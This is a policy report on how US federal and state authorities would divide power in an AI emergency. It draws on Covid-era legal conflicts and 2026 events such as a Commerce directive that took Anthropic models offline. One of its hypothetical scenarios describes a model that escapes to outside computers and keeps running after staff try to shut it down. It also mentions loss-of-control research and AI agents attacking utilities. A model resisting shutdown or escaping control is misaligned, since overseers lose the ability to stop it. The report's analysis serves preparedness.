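# State and Federal Coordination Failures in an AI Emergency

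## What an AI emergency is and how emergency powers are divided

The United States divides emergency powers between the federal government and the fifty states. The states have a general power to protect their residents, and they and their cities and counties employ most emergency responders. The federal government has specific listed powers and more money. Congress and the state legislatures wrote the rules for working together mainly for floods, storms and fires, and this arrangement works fairly well for those. It did much worse in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the two levels of government issued conflicting orders, bid against each other for supplies and lost track of each other's data. Whether the same problems would arise in an emergency involving artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the kind of emergency and on who has the power to act.

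An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm faster than ordinary regulation can respond. The cause may be misuse, a malfunction, or loss of control, in which the system acts outside the limits set by its developer or operator and they cannot promptly stop it. There is no agreed threshold for serious harm. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on emergency planning in China, sets the minimum for an AI catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. That is close to the threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. An emergency can begin well below that level because the definition includes harm that has not happened yet.

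### Three cases

In the utility attack, AI agents working for a criminal gang break into the control systems of power and water companies in six states over one weekend, choosing targets and changing tactics with almost no human help. In the pathogen case, someone with modest training uses an AI model's advice to make a dangerous microbe and releases it at an airport. In the escaped model case, a model that a developer is still testing internally gains access to outside computers and keeps running there after staff try to shut it down.

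The utility attack is the easiest scenario to imagine. People using AI tools are finding software flaws much faster than they did a year ago. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, which advises state and local governments, puts the number of newly disclosed flaws at about 4,274 in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026 (Quinlan, 2026, *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*). Rose estimates that about 90% of disclosed flaws are of no practical use to an attacker, which still leaves about 1,700 from October 2026. Most of these are in products that governments buy from vendors, so a thinly staffed security team has to wait for the vendor's patch, then test and install it.

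For the pathogen case, the public evidence is thinner. According to *GAO: AI-generated attack plans raise preparedness questions for first responders* (Carey, 2026), Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, got plans for mass-casualty and power-grid attacks from four major chatbots. Much more is needed to turn a written plan into a working weapon. But if someone did build and release one, the first sign would be sick people in several cities days later, and doctors could not tell from blood tests that an AI model had helped.

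Experts disagree about what would count as an escaped model. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A study summarized in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* found that some definitions cover failures already happening in current systems, while others apply only to far more advanced AI. Instead of relying on a definition, the study drew 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that there is extensive research on preventing such an event but very little on what to do afterwards.

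*US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) describes the federal Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which rates cyberattacks from level zero (white, an unconfirmed or insignificant incident) to level five (black, an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives). The utility attack would register on this scale within hours. For loss of control, however, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Future Society, which works on AI emergency planning with federal and state officials, counts three jurisdictions that require developers to report AI incidents (California, New York and the European Union). It adds that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

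### The division of power

States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their people. Under it a governor can close a beach, a health officer can quarantine a household, and a legislature can require AI developers to report accidents, all without relying on a specific clause of the US Constitution. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. In practice, the police power is harder to use on AI systems run from outside the state. Ohio can order a hospital in Cleveland to disconnect an AI system, but it has far less control over the underlying model if the servers are in Virginia and the company is in California.

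Congress, by contrast, needs a source in the Constitution for everything it does. Under the commerce power it regulates trade among the states. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, sell to customers in every state, so there is little doubt that Congress could regulate them. Under the spending power it can offer the states money with conditions attached, as long as a state could realistically refuse the offer. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let Congress hold back a small share of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) the Court found that Congress had gone too far by threatening to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money if the state did not expand the program.

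Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and it takes several forms. Even in an emergency, a presidential announcement does not override state law if it has no basis in a statute or the president's constitutional powers.

Federal law is supreme, but under the anti-commandeering rule Washington may not order state governments to carry out federal policy. In the leading case, *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs challenged a law that required local law enforcement chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal system was ready. The Court held, five to four, that Congress could not compel state or local officers to administer a federal program. It left open whether Congress may require states simply to hand over information. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the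 rule to federal laws that prohibit states from legislating. New Jersey wanted to authorize sports betting, and the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from doing so. Congress may still regulate bookmakers directly.

If Congress passed a law requiring developers to shut down an escaped model, federal agents could enforce it against the company. But Congress could not order the California Highway Patrol to close the data center or, in the pathogen case, order state health departments to search for the microbe. It would have to persuade them, pay them or send federal personnel. State officials often cooperate willingly, but problems arise when they disagree with the federal plan or receive several federal plans at once.

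### The normal course of a disaster

In a hurricane, the emergency system works as designed. Local firefighters, police and emergency managers respond first. If the county runs short of resources, it asks the state for help, and the governor declares an emergency under state law. The declaration typically frees money, suspends some regulations and brings in the National Guard. Other states may send crews under mutual aid agreements, which set the terms in advance. Governors have also declared emergencies over cyberattacks, as Louisiana's did in July 2019 after attacks on several school systems.

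The federal government steps in only after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* describes federal help as supplemental, available "only if requested and approved". The Stafford Act of 1988 governs this help and lets the president make two kinds of declaration. An emergency declaration covers any occasion on which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or prevent a catastrophe. Spending under it is initially capped at $5 million, but the president can exceed the cap by reporting to Congress. A major disaster declaration makes many more kinds of aid available, including grants to households and money to rebuild public facilities, with the federal government generally paying at least 75% of the rebuilding costs.

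According to FEMA's *Stafford Act*, the president may declare a major disaster only when a governor or tribal chief executive asks and certifies that the event is more than the state and its localities can handle. The governor normally has 30 days to ask. State and federal inspectors survey the damage together, although the Code of Federal Regulations allows FEMA to waive the joint survey after an unusually severe event. The president alone then decides. Brown (2026) reports in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that the current administration's handling of these requests has left states unsure what support they can count on.

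The president may declare an emergency without a governor's request only when the federal government has the main responsibility for the matter. This exception does not apply to major disaster declarations. President Clinton used it in 1995 after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, and President Trump used it for the whole country in March 2020.

AI events fit these categories poorly. The statute defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". On a plain reading, this would exclude a utility attack that blacked out a state for two weeks without causing a fire, flood, or explosion. The pathogen case is arguable, because the 2020 declarations treated a pandemic as a natural catastrophe, but a deliberately made pathogen may not count as natural. An escaped model that had so far only stolen passwords would have caused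 no physical damage for inspectors to assess. An emergency declaration would probably be available in all three cases, since it covers threats as well as damage, but it authorizes less assistance than a major disaster declaration.

### Other federal statutes

Three more laws often come up in discussions of national emergencies. The Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency without waiting for a governor, which frees money and loosens rules for 90 days at a time. The secretary can also issue quarantine rules to stop disease from crossing state or national borders. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders before other customers' orders and direct where scarce materials go, but most of it expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president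 block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, so the law is poorly suited to an emergency caused by an American company's escaped model.

When Washington forced AI models offline in June 2026, it used export controls rather than any of the three. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two of its models to any foreign person, and the company concluded that it had to switch them off for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that it is unsettled whether those controls apply when a foreigner uses a model hosted in the United States.

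### Who does what

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates federal disaster aid and pays for much of it. It can assign tasks to other federal agencies but cannot command a governor. Its money is also limited. E&E News' *FEMA canceled $11B in disaster payments to states* reports that the agency put off $11 billion in payments to keep its disaster fund solvent.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), like FEMA, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies about their own computers, but it can mostly offer only advice, scanning and technical help to a state government or a city water company. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and local utilities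 get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Under a draft national plan that Matthews describes, the FBI would pursue the attackers in a major cyber incident while CISA helped the victims.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models with the cooperation of their developers. It has no power to make a company submit a model or withdraw one, and the same executive order expressly bars reading its voluntary testing scheme as authority for mandatory licensing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White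 House office. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the center into law. Since October, a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton has been charged with coordinating Washington's AI work, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*.

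The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the state's disaster response. Under SB 53, it also receives frontier developers' reports of "critical safety incidents", the AI events they must disclose, but the law does not give it the power to halt a model. State attorneys general can investigate companies, sue them and ask a judge for an urgent order. In most states, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the governor cannot simply tell the attorney general what to do.

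The office with the technical staff to evaluate a model has no power to issue orders, while governors have considerable power to do so but little ability to examine a model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning to examine how well the federal government could detect and prepare for urgent AI threats, but much of the response would fall to officials outside the federal government.

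### When every state is hit at once

The Stafford Act sequence assumes that a disaster is confined to one area, so that unaffected neighbors can send crews and the federal government has only a handful of requests to consider. In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic affected every state at once. On April 11, President Trump approved Wyoming's request, and for the first time all fifty states had major disaster declarations at the same time. The governor's certificate normally distinguishes places that need help from those that can manage, but now every governor could sign it truthfully. The president had to decide which state to help first instead of whether to help a state.

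A software failure can cause the same situation in an afternoon. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage cut many state and local government organizations off from email, and some from shared files and Teams messaging, during a week of failures that also hit banks and airlines. Quinlan's report attributes the outages to IT administration errors, not attackers. The governments still lost, all at once, the tools they would have used to call for help, and Rose urged them to plan a backup.

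The utility attack falls between a hurricane, which hits a few states, and the 2020 pandemic, which hit all of them. Six states are affected, and others could be hit later. When a hurricane heads for Florida, neighboring states can see on a map whether they are in its path and decide whether to send repair crews. A governor whose power companies run the same software as those in the six states can't tell whether their state is next, and so has a good reason to keep crews at home.

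## Conflicting federal and state orders during Covid

When governors began closing businesses in March 2020, the main precedent supporting them was *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a local pastor, refused and was fined $5. The Supreme Court upheld the fine, holding that a state's police power covers compulsory vaccination and that the state may let a local board decide whether to require it. The Court said judges should step in only when a health measure has no real connection to public health or plainly violates constitutional rights.

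Constitutional rights limited what governors could order. In May 2020 the Supreme Court declined, five to four, to block California's caps on church attendance. In November, after Justice Barrett had replaced Justice Ginsburg, it blocked New York's caps by the same margin because they treated worship worse than comparable activities. But few judges doubted that a state could close a bar or a gym. The federal government has no police power, so a federal agency needed an act of Congress to do the same. Most disputes over federal orders between 2020 and 2022 were about whether such an act existed.

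### Who could reopen the country

California's governor ordered residents to stay home on March 19, 2020, and within about three weeks most other governors had done the same. President Trump issued no national order. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published recommendations that changed how people behaved but, as Good Morning America pointed out, had no legal force.

On April 13 Trump claimed the power to end the closures. "When somebody is president of the United States, the authority is total," he said. According to WSVN, a Miami television station, he repeatedly declined to say where that authority came from. The same day, ten governors in the Northeast and on the West Coast announced that they would plan their reopening jointly. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the announcement surprised White House officials. Andrew Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor,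 replied to Trump that the country had a president, not a king. Chris Sununu, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, made the legal point that the states had ordered the closures, so it was up to the states to undo them.

White House officials did not intend to enforce the claim by forcing any state to reopen, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported, though they had talked to some states, including Texas and Tennessee, about reopening sooner. On April 14 Trump said he would not pressure governors, and when reporters asked about withholding federal aid, he said he was not making a threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington*. The dispute had lasted a day, and no court had considered it. The governors were almost certainly right, because Trump had named no statute, and even Congress, which could probably have overridden many of the business closures, could not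 have ordered state officials to carry out a reopening.

On April 16 the White House published guidelines for reopening in three phases, the first to begin after a 14-day decline in cases. The next day Trump urged his Twitter followers to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, whose Democratic governors were still keeping businesses closed. Then Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, let gyms, barbers and tattoo parlors reopen from April 24, before the state had recorded the 14-day decline. Trump said he strongly disagreed but left the decision to Kemp, who went ahead.

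### Quarantines at state lines

States also restricted travelers from other states. In late March 2020 Florida told people arriving from the New York area to isolate for 14 days, and Rhode Island state troopers began stopping cars with New York license plates. New York Governor Andrew Cuomo threatened to sue Rhode Island, whose governor then extended the quarantine to visitors from every state. On March 28 Trump said he was considering a federal quarantine of New York, New Jersey and part of Connecticut. Cuomo objected, and that evening Trump settled for a CDC travel advisory. In June New York, New Jersey and Connecticut imposed their own 14-day quarantine on travelers from states with high infection rates, including Florida, and by late July their list covered more than thirty states.

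The Constitution protects travel between states, and several people sued over state quarantine rules. In Maine, campground owners challenged a 14-day quarantine in May 2020 with the support of the US Justice Department. A federal judge refused to block it, and an appeals court upheld his decision in January 2021, months after Maine had begun letting visitors show a negative test instead of quarantining. A federal judge in Hawaii also refused to block that state's quarantine. Courts generally left the rules in place, so truckers and families visiting sick relatives had to look up different rules for each state they entered.

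### One state, two branches

In Wisconsin the conflict was between Democratic governor Tony Evers and a Republican legislature. Evers declared a health emergency on March 12, 2020. Andrea Palm, whom he had picked to run the state health department, issued a stay-at-home order on March 24 and replaced it on April 16 with Emergency Order 28, due to last until May 26. The new order closed businesses that Palm had not classed as essential, banned private gatherings between households and carried a penalty of up to 30 days in jail. It allowed golf but not miniature golf. Unlike her earlier order, it relied only on the health department's own powers, not on the governor's emergency declaration.

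The legislature went straight to the state's highest court on April 21. On May 13, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020) that Order 28 was unenforceable, apart from its closure of schools. The majority's main reason was that Palm had not followed the state's rulemaking process, which gives legislators a say. Under Wisconsin law, a "general order of general application" with the force of law is a rule and must go through that process. Palm argued that her order was not general because it dealt with one outbreak for a limited time. The majority relied on a 1979 case about flood-plain zoning, which treated an order as general if new people could join the group it covered. Order 28 met that test because it applied to anyone who entered Wisconsin. The majority also held that the state's law on communicable disease, which lets the department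 take "all emergency measures necessary", did not authorize confining everyone at home.

Justice Hagedorn, a conservative, dissented. He reasoned that an order that would mean nothing once the outbreak ended was not a rule. The majority pointed to the state's emergency procedure, which lets an agency skip the usual notice and hearings. In their brief for state legislators, *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, Henning and Grosz (2020) estimate that this procedure takes at least about two weeks when an agency starts from scratch. The majority noted that a governor's emergency powers last 60 days, which it considered more than enough time to make a rule properly. It contrasted a pandemic, which goes on for months, with a forest fire, where a governor has to act without debate.

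The ruling took effect at once, with nothing to replace the order. Evers told the Chicago Tribune that new rules could take weeks and that by then the "ship may have sailed", according to ABA Journal's *Wisconsin Supreme Court strikes down state stay-at-home order issued by health official*. Dane County, which includes the state capital, quickly adopted most of the old order, so bars could open in some counties but not others. In October 2020 Palm limited the size of indoor gatherings, again without rulemaking, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court later struck that order down for the same reason. In March 2021 the court held that Evers could not keep declaring new emergencies over the same pandemic.

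### Three CDC orders and a law from 1944

The CDC based its strongest orders on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. The section's first sentence authorizes regulations that federal health officials judge necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. The second lists what officials may do to enforce those regulations: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, destruction of contaminated animals and goods, "and other measures". The government read the first sentence as a broad grant of power, while its opponents argued that the list showed the power was narrow.

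The leading case concerned evictions. In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from federally supported housing for 120 days, and it let the ban lapse in July. On September 4 the CDC imposed its own ban, which covered all rental housing in the country and carried penalties of up to $250,000 and a year in jail. It reasoned that evicted tenants would move, some across state lines, and spread the virus. Landlord groups sued in November. A federal judge ruled the ban unlawful in May 2021 but kept it in place during the appeal. In June the Supreme Court also left it in place, because Justice Kavanaugh, though he thought it unlawful, was willing to let it run for its last few weeks. It expired on July 31. Three days later the CDC issued a nearly identical ban, limited to counties with high transmission. By late August that included over 90% of counties.

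The Supreme Court ended the eviction ban on August 26, 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. Six justices held that the measures listed in the 1944 statute act directly on the disease, whereas an eviction ban affects its spread only indirectly, through uncertain predictions about who would move and where. Even if the wording were ambiguous, they added, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to use powers of vast economic and political significance or to intrude on an area of state law such as landlord and tenant law. Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the same section undisputedly allows quarantine, which restricts people far more than a limit on evictions. He also argued that Congress had shown its support for the ban in December 2020, when it cited section 361 in extending the ban by a month. The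 majority drew the opposite conclusion from the following summer, when Congress knew the ban was expiring and did not renew it.

The CDC halted cruises in March 2020 and in October replaced the halt with a four-phase plan for resuming them, which required onboard laboratories and test voyages. It published almost no instructions for the test voyages until the following spring. Florida sued in April 2021 in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (*State of Florida v. Becerra*, 2021). To have standing, the state had to show that it had itself been injured, and it reported paying about $20 million in unemployment benefits to former cruise workers, compared with under $500,000 in a normal year. Judge Steven Merryday sent the two sides to a mediator, who declared an impasse. On June 18 he ruled for Florida, holding that the CDC had probably exceeded its powers under the 1944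 law. He wrote that the agency could cite no precedent for in effect closing an entire industry.

An appeals court put that ruling on hold on July 17, then unexpectedly reversed itself on July 23, shortly after Florida had gone to the Supreme Court (Howe, *Florida asks court to lift CDC restrictions on cruise industry*). Meanwhile, federal and state rules gave cruise lines incompatible incentives. The CDC let a ship skip its test voyage if 95% of its passengers and 98% of its crew were vaccinated, while a Florida law in force from July 1 forbade businesses to ask customers for proof of vaccination. Norwegian Cruise Line sued Florida and won a temporary order in August 2021. An appeals court sided with the state in October 2022, by which time the decision had little effect on cruise passengers.

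The mask requirement on planes, trains and buses lasted longest. The CDC imposed it in February 2021, and two travelers and a nonprofit sued that July. On April 18, 2022, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle struck it down nationwide. She read "sanitation" in the 1944 list to mean active cleaning, which masks do not do, and faulted the CDC for skipping public comment and explaining the order inadequately. Federal officials stopped enforcing it the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Health Freedom Defense Fund, Inc. v. Biden*. The government appealed, but the federal health emergency ended in May 2023, and the mask order would have ended with it. In June the appeals court declared the case moot and threw out Mizelle's ruling, so it binds no other judge. The Network for Public Health Law's *The CDC Transportation Mask Mandate and Mootness* (2023) concludes that it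 is unclear whether the CDC could issue such an order again, and warns that this uncertainty could slow the federal government's response next time.

### Two vaccine rules

In November 2021 the Biden administration issued two vaccine rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told employers with 100 or more workers, who together employed about 84 million people, to require that workers either be vaccinated or wear masks and test weekly. The federal health department required vaccination, with medical and religious exemptions, for more than 10 million workers at facilities that receive Medicare or Medicaid money.

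Twenty-seven Republican-led states were among those that challenged the OSHA rule (Treasury & Risk 2022). Opponents sued in every federal circuit, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022). One appeals court blocked the rule, then a lottery sent the combined cases to another, which reinstated it. Two groups of states also won orders suspending the health-worker rule in roughly half the country. A Texas hospital faced both a federal rule requiring it to vaccinate its staff and an October order from Governor Greg Abbott forbidding it to compel anyone who objected for reasons of conscience.

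The Supreme Court ruled on two federal vaccine rules on January 13, 2022, and Howe's *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement for large workplaces* sets out the reasoning. In *NFIB v. OSHA*, six justices blocked the vaccine-or-test rule for large workplaces because Congress had told OSHA to deal with the dangers of work, and people catch Covid wherever they gather. In *Biden v. Missouri*, five justices allowed the vaccine rule for health workers because the Department of Health and Human Services had long set safety conditions for hospitals that take federal money, and a vaccine requirement fit among them. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in both majorities. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Biden v. Missouri*, wrote that vaccine mandates belong to the states' police power and cited *Zucht v. King*, a 1922 decision that upheld a Texas city's smallpox vaccination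 rule for schools (Education Week, *Supreme Court Blocks Biden Vaccine Mandate Applying to Schools*, 2022).

### Late rulings and no referee

| Order | Issued | Decisive ruling | Order to ruling | Lawsuit to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin stay-at-home order | Apr 2020 | May 2020 | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | Struck down |
| CDC eviction ban | Sep 2020 | Aug 2021 | 12 months | 9 months | Struck down |
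| CDC cruise order | Oct 2020 | Jul 2021 | 9 months | 3.5 months | Blocked in Florida |
| CDC transport masks | Feb 2021 | Apr 2022 | 14 months | 9 months | Struck down, ruling later erased |
| OSHA vaccine-or-test rule | Nov 2021 | Jan 2022 | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | Blocked |
| Health-worker vaccine rule | Nov 2021 | Jan 2022 | 10 weeks | 9 weeks | Allowed |

The fastest ruling took three weeks, even though the court took the case directly instead of waiting for lower courts. The CDC's eviction ban ran for nearly a year before the Supreme Court ended it, although the justices found it difficult to imagine the landlords losing. The delay hurt landlords, who went without rent under an order the CDC had no power to issue, and tenants, who lost their protection in the middle of the Delta wave.

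The judges in these cases decided whether a particular agency had a particular power, but neither they nor anyone else could decide who should be in charge. The fights over reopening and over Rhode Island's roadblocks ended because one side backed down. One state can sue another in the Supreme Court, but such cases usually take years. Congress could have settled most of the disputes over federal orders with a sentence of legislation. The main law it had already passed for overriding states in a health emergency, the PREP Act, covers vaccines, tests and treatments but not evictions or travel.

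### The defense of divided authority

Divided authority has serious defenders. In March 2020 there was no national stay-at-home order, but governors could issue their own. If only Washington had held that power, there might have been no order at all. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in the OSHA case, argued that the choice between lives and livelihoods belonged to the states and Congress, whose members answer to voters. The three dissenters replied that OSHA knew about workplaces and that its leaders also answered to an elected president. After the ruling, President Biden said that protecting workers was now up to states and employers, and states that wanted a mandate could still impose one.

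The argument is a strong reason to let states act but a weaker reason to let each state decide alone. States' freedom to set their own rules allowed California to close early and Georgia to reopen early, and the virus crossed state borders in both cases.

### Old laws and AI

A federal official in an AI emergency would probably have to work from old statutes too. In the pathogen case, section 361(a) would support disinfecting the airport and quarantining passengers, which is close to what Congress had in mind in 1944. It would hardly support a CDC order to withdraw the AI model that had helped the attacker, because such an order would act on the disease about as indirectly as a ban on evictions. The export controls that the federal government used in June 2026 raise a similar doubt, because they were designed to keep technology from foreigners. The Covid rulings may limit export controls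 less, because an order about one company's models is much narrower than a rule for 84 million workers, and judges tend to defer more to the executive on national security.

In an AI emergency, state officials would also have to check their own statutes. Wisconsin's definition of a rule exempts orders directed at a specifically named person or group. Under the reasoning in *Palm*, a state agency with the right statutory power could order one named developer to cut off access to a model the same day. If it instead ordered every business in Wisconsin to disconnect that model, it would be making a rule, which would take about two weeks.

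## Who could order an AI model stopped

A shutdown order is a government order to stop running, training or offering an AI model. Neither Congress nor the California legislature has passed a law that expressly gives an official the power to issue one, although several 2026 proposals would. The closest thing to a shutdown order so far is the export control directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026.

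### The June directive from start to finish

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. On Friday the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to halt foreign access to both. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story. Commerce needed no approval from outside the executive branch, so it could act three days after the release on evidence that nobody else had seen.

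A state official would have less information. California would rely mainly on the developer's own reports. SB 53 (text on CounselStack) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The directive told Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied but said the government's rationale was wrong (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). A hosted model, one that customers reach over the internet, is technically easy to stop because the developer and any cloud companies that resell it can stop answering requests. An order would have to name internal use and further training to stop those too. Copies outside the developer's control keep running whatever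 the developer does.

Both models were offline, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports, so Americans lost the service too. By July 1, less than three weeks later, the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and access was back. Zafar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that Anthropic still had not learned the reason for the controls.

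No judge ruled on the directive. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. If Anthropic had sued, it would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and both are harder to prove than that a decision was badly explained.

The Constitution lets officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards when the danger is urgent. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which federal inspectors could order a mine to stop work at once if it put the public in imminent danger, because the mine's owner could get a prompt hearing later. An AI developer could also challenge a stop order under the First Amendment, since models produce text and people use them to write. But in January 2025 the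 Court deferred heavily to the government's national security reasons when it upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

### Other federal powers

Export controls could stop the models only through the rules on foreigners. The government would need another statute to stop an American model for American users.

A shutdown order under the Defense Production Act would probably fail in court, given how the Supreme Court read the 1944 public health law in the eviction case. The act does let the president allocate materials and services for the national defense, which Congress has defined to include protecting critical infrastructure. Commerce's regulations under the act also provide for directives that require a company to do something or to refrain from doing it. The government has closed businesses with this kind of power before. In October 1942 the War Production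 Board, acting under wartime laws that preceded the act, ordered nonessential gold mines to shut. But the board did this to free miners and equipment for metals the war effort needed, whereas an order that stopped a model because it was dangerous would not allocate anything.

The act is more useful for collecting evidence, because it lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this power to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the power comes from the statute, so a later president could use it again as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

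Government lawyers could probably show the foreign interest that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires, since most frontier developers have foreign investors and customers. They would have a harder time showing the threat from abroad that the act also requires. The act also bars the president from regulating the flow of "information or informational materials" across borders. In 2020, federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. An AI company would argue that a chatbot's answers are also information.

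Commerce has another set of rules, based on the same emergency law, for technology supplied by companies controlled by foreign adversaries. In June 2024 it used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. It could also use them to ban a Chinese AI service, but not one from a company under American control.

In the escaped model case, none of these powers would help much, because the developer's staff have already tried to shut the model down. Officials would need access to the outside computers where it is running. The best precedent is a search warrant from April 2021, when a court let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers across the country without first asking the owners. This worked because investigators knew what the files looked like and where to find them, so a model that kept moving would be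 harder to remove.

No existing federal statute clearly supports stopping an American company's model for everyone, but the federal government may not need one, because the companies want export licenses, federal contracts and good relations with the White House.

### Voluntary vetting

On June 2, ten days before the Anthropic directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, Trump pulled that draft hours before a signing ceremony in May over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China.

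Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how national security agencies build a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may ask whether an unreleased model scores high enough to count as a covered model. Since the benchmark measures cyber skills, it would be of little use in the pathogen case. The order cites no statute that could support a mandate, and another Just Security article argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system based on the order.

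The administration still pressured OpenAI into limiting the release of its GPT-5.6 models without a mandate. On June 26, soon after Anthropic lost two models in one evening, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release them only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this should not become the long-term default.

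In early August the administration finished the detailed framework and declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the tests secret but publish a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they are under review.

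Meanwhile, by September the leading developers had made voluntary commitments to let outsiders see more of their work. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that this was not enough, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wrote that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and called for government standards and mandatory independent audits. In an emergency, the more serious gap is that both the voluntary commitments and federal vetting depend on companies' cooperation. Federal vetting takes place before release, and a company that disagreed with officials about a model already in use could refuse to withdraw it.

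### Proposals in Congress

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. This power would apply only in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu, who has since become chair of the House Democratic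 caucus, wants the bill passed before the new Congress sits in January.

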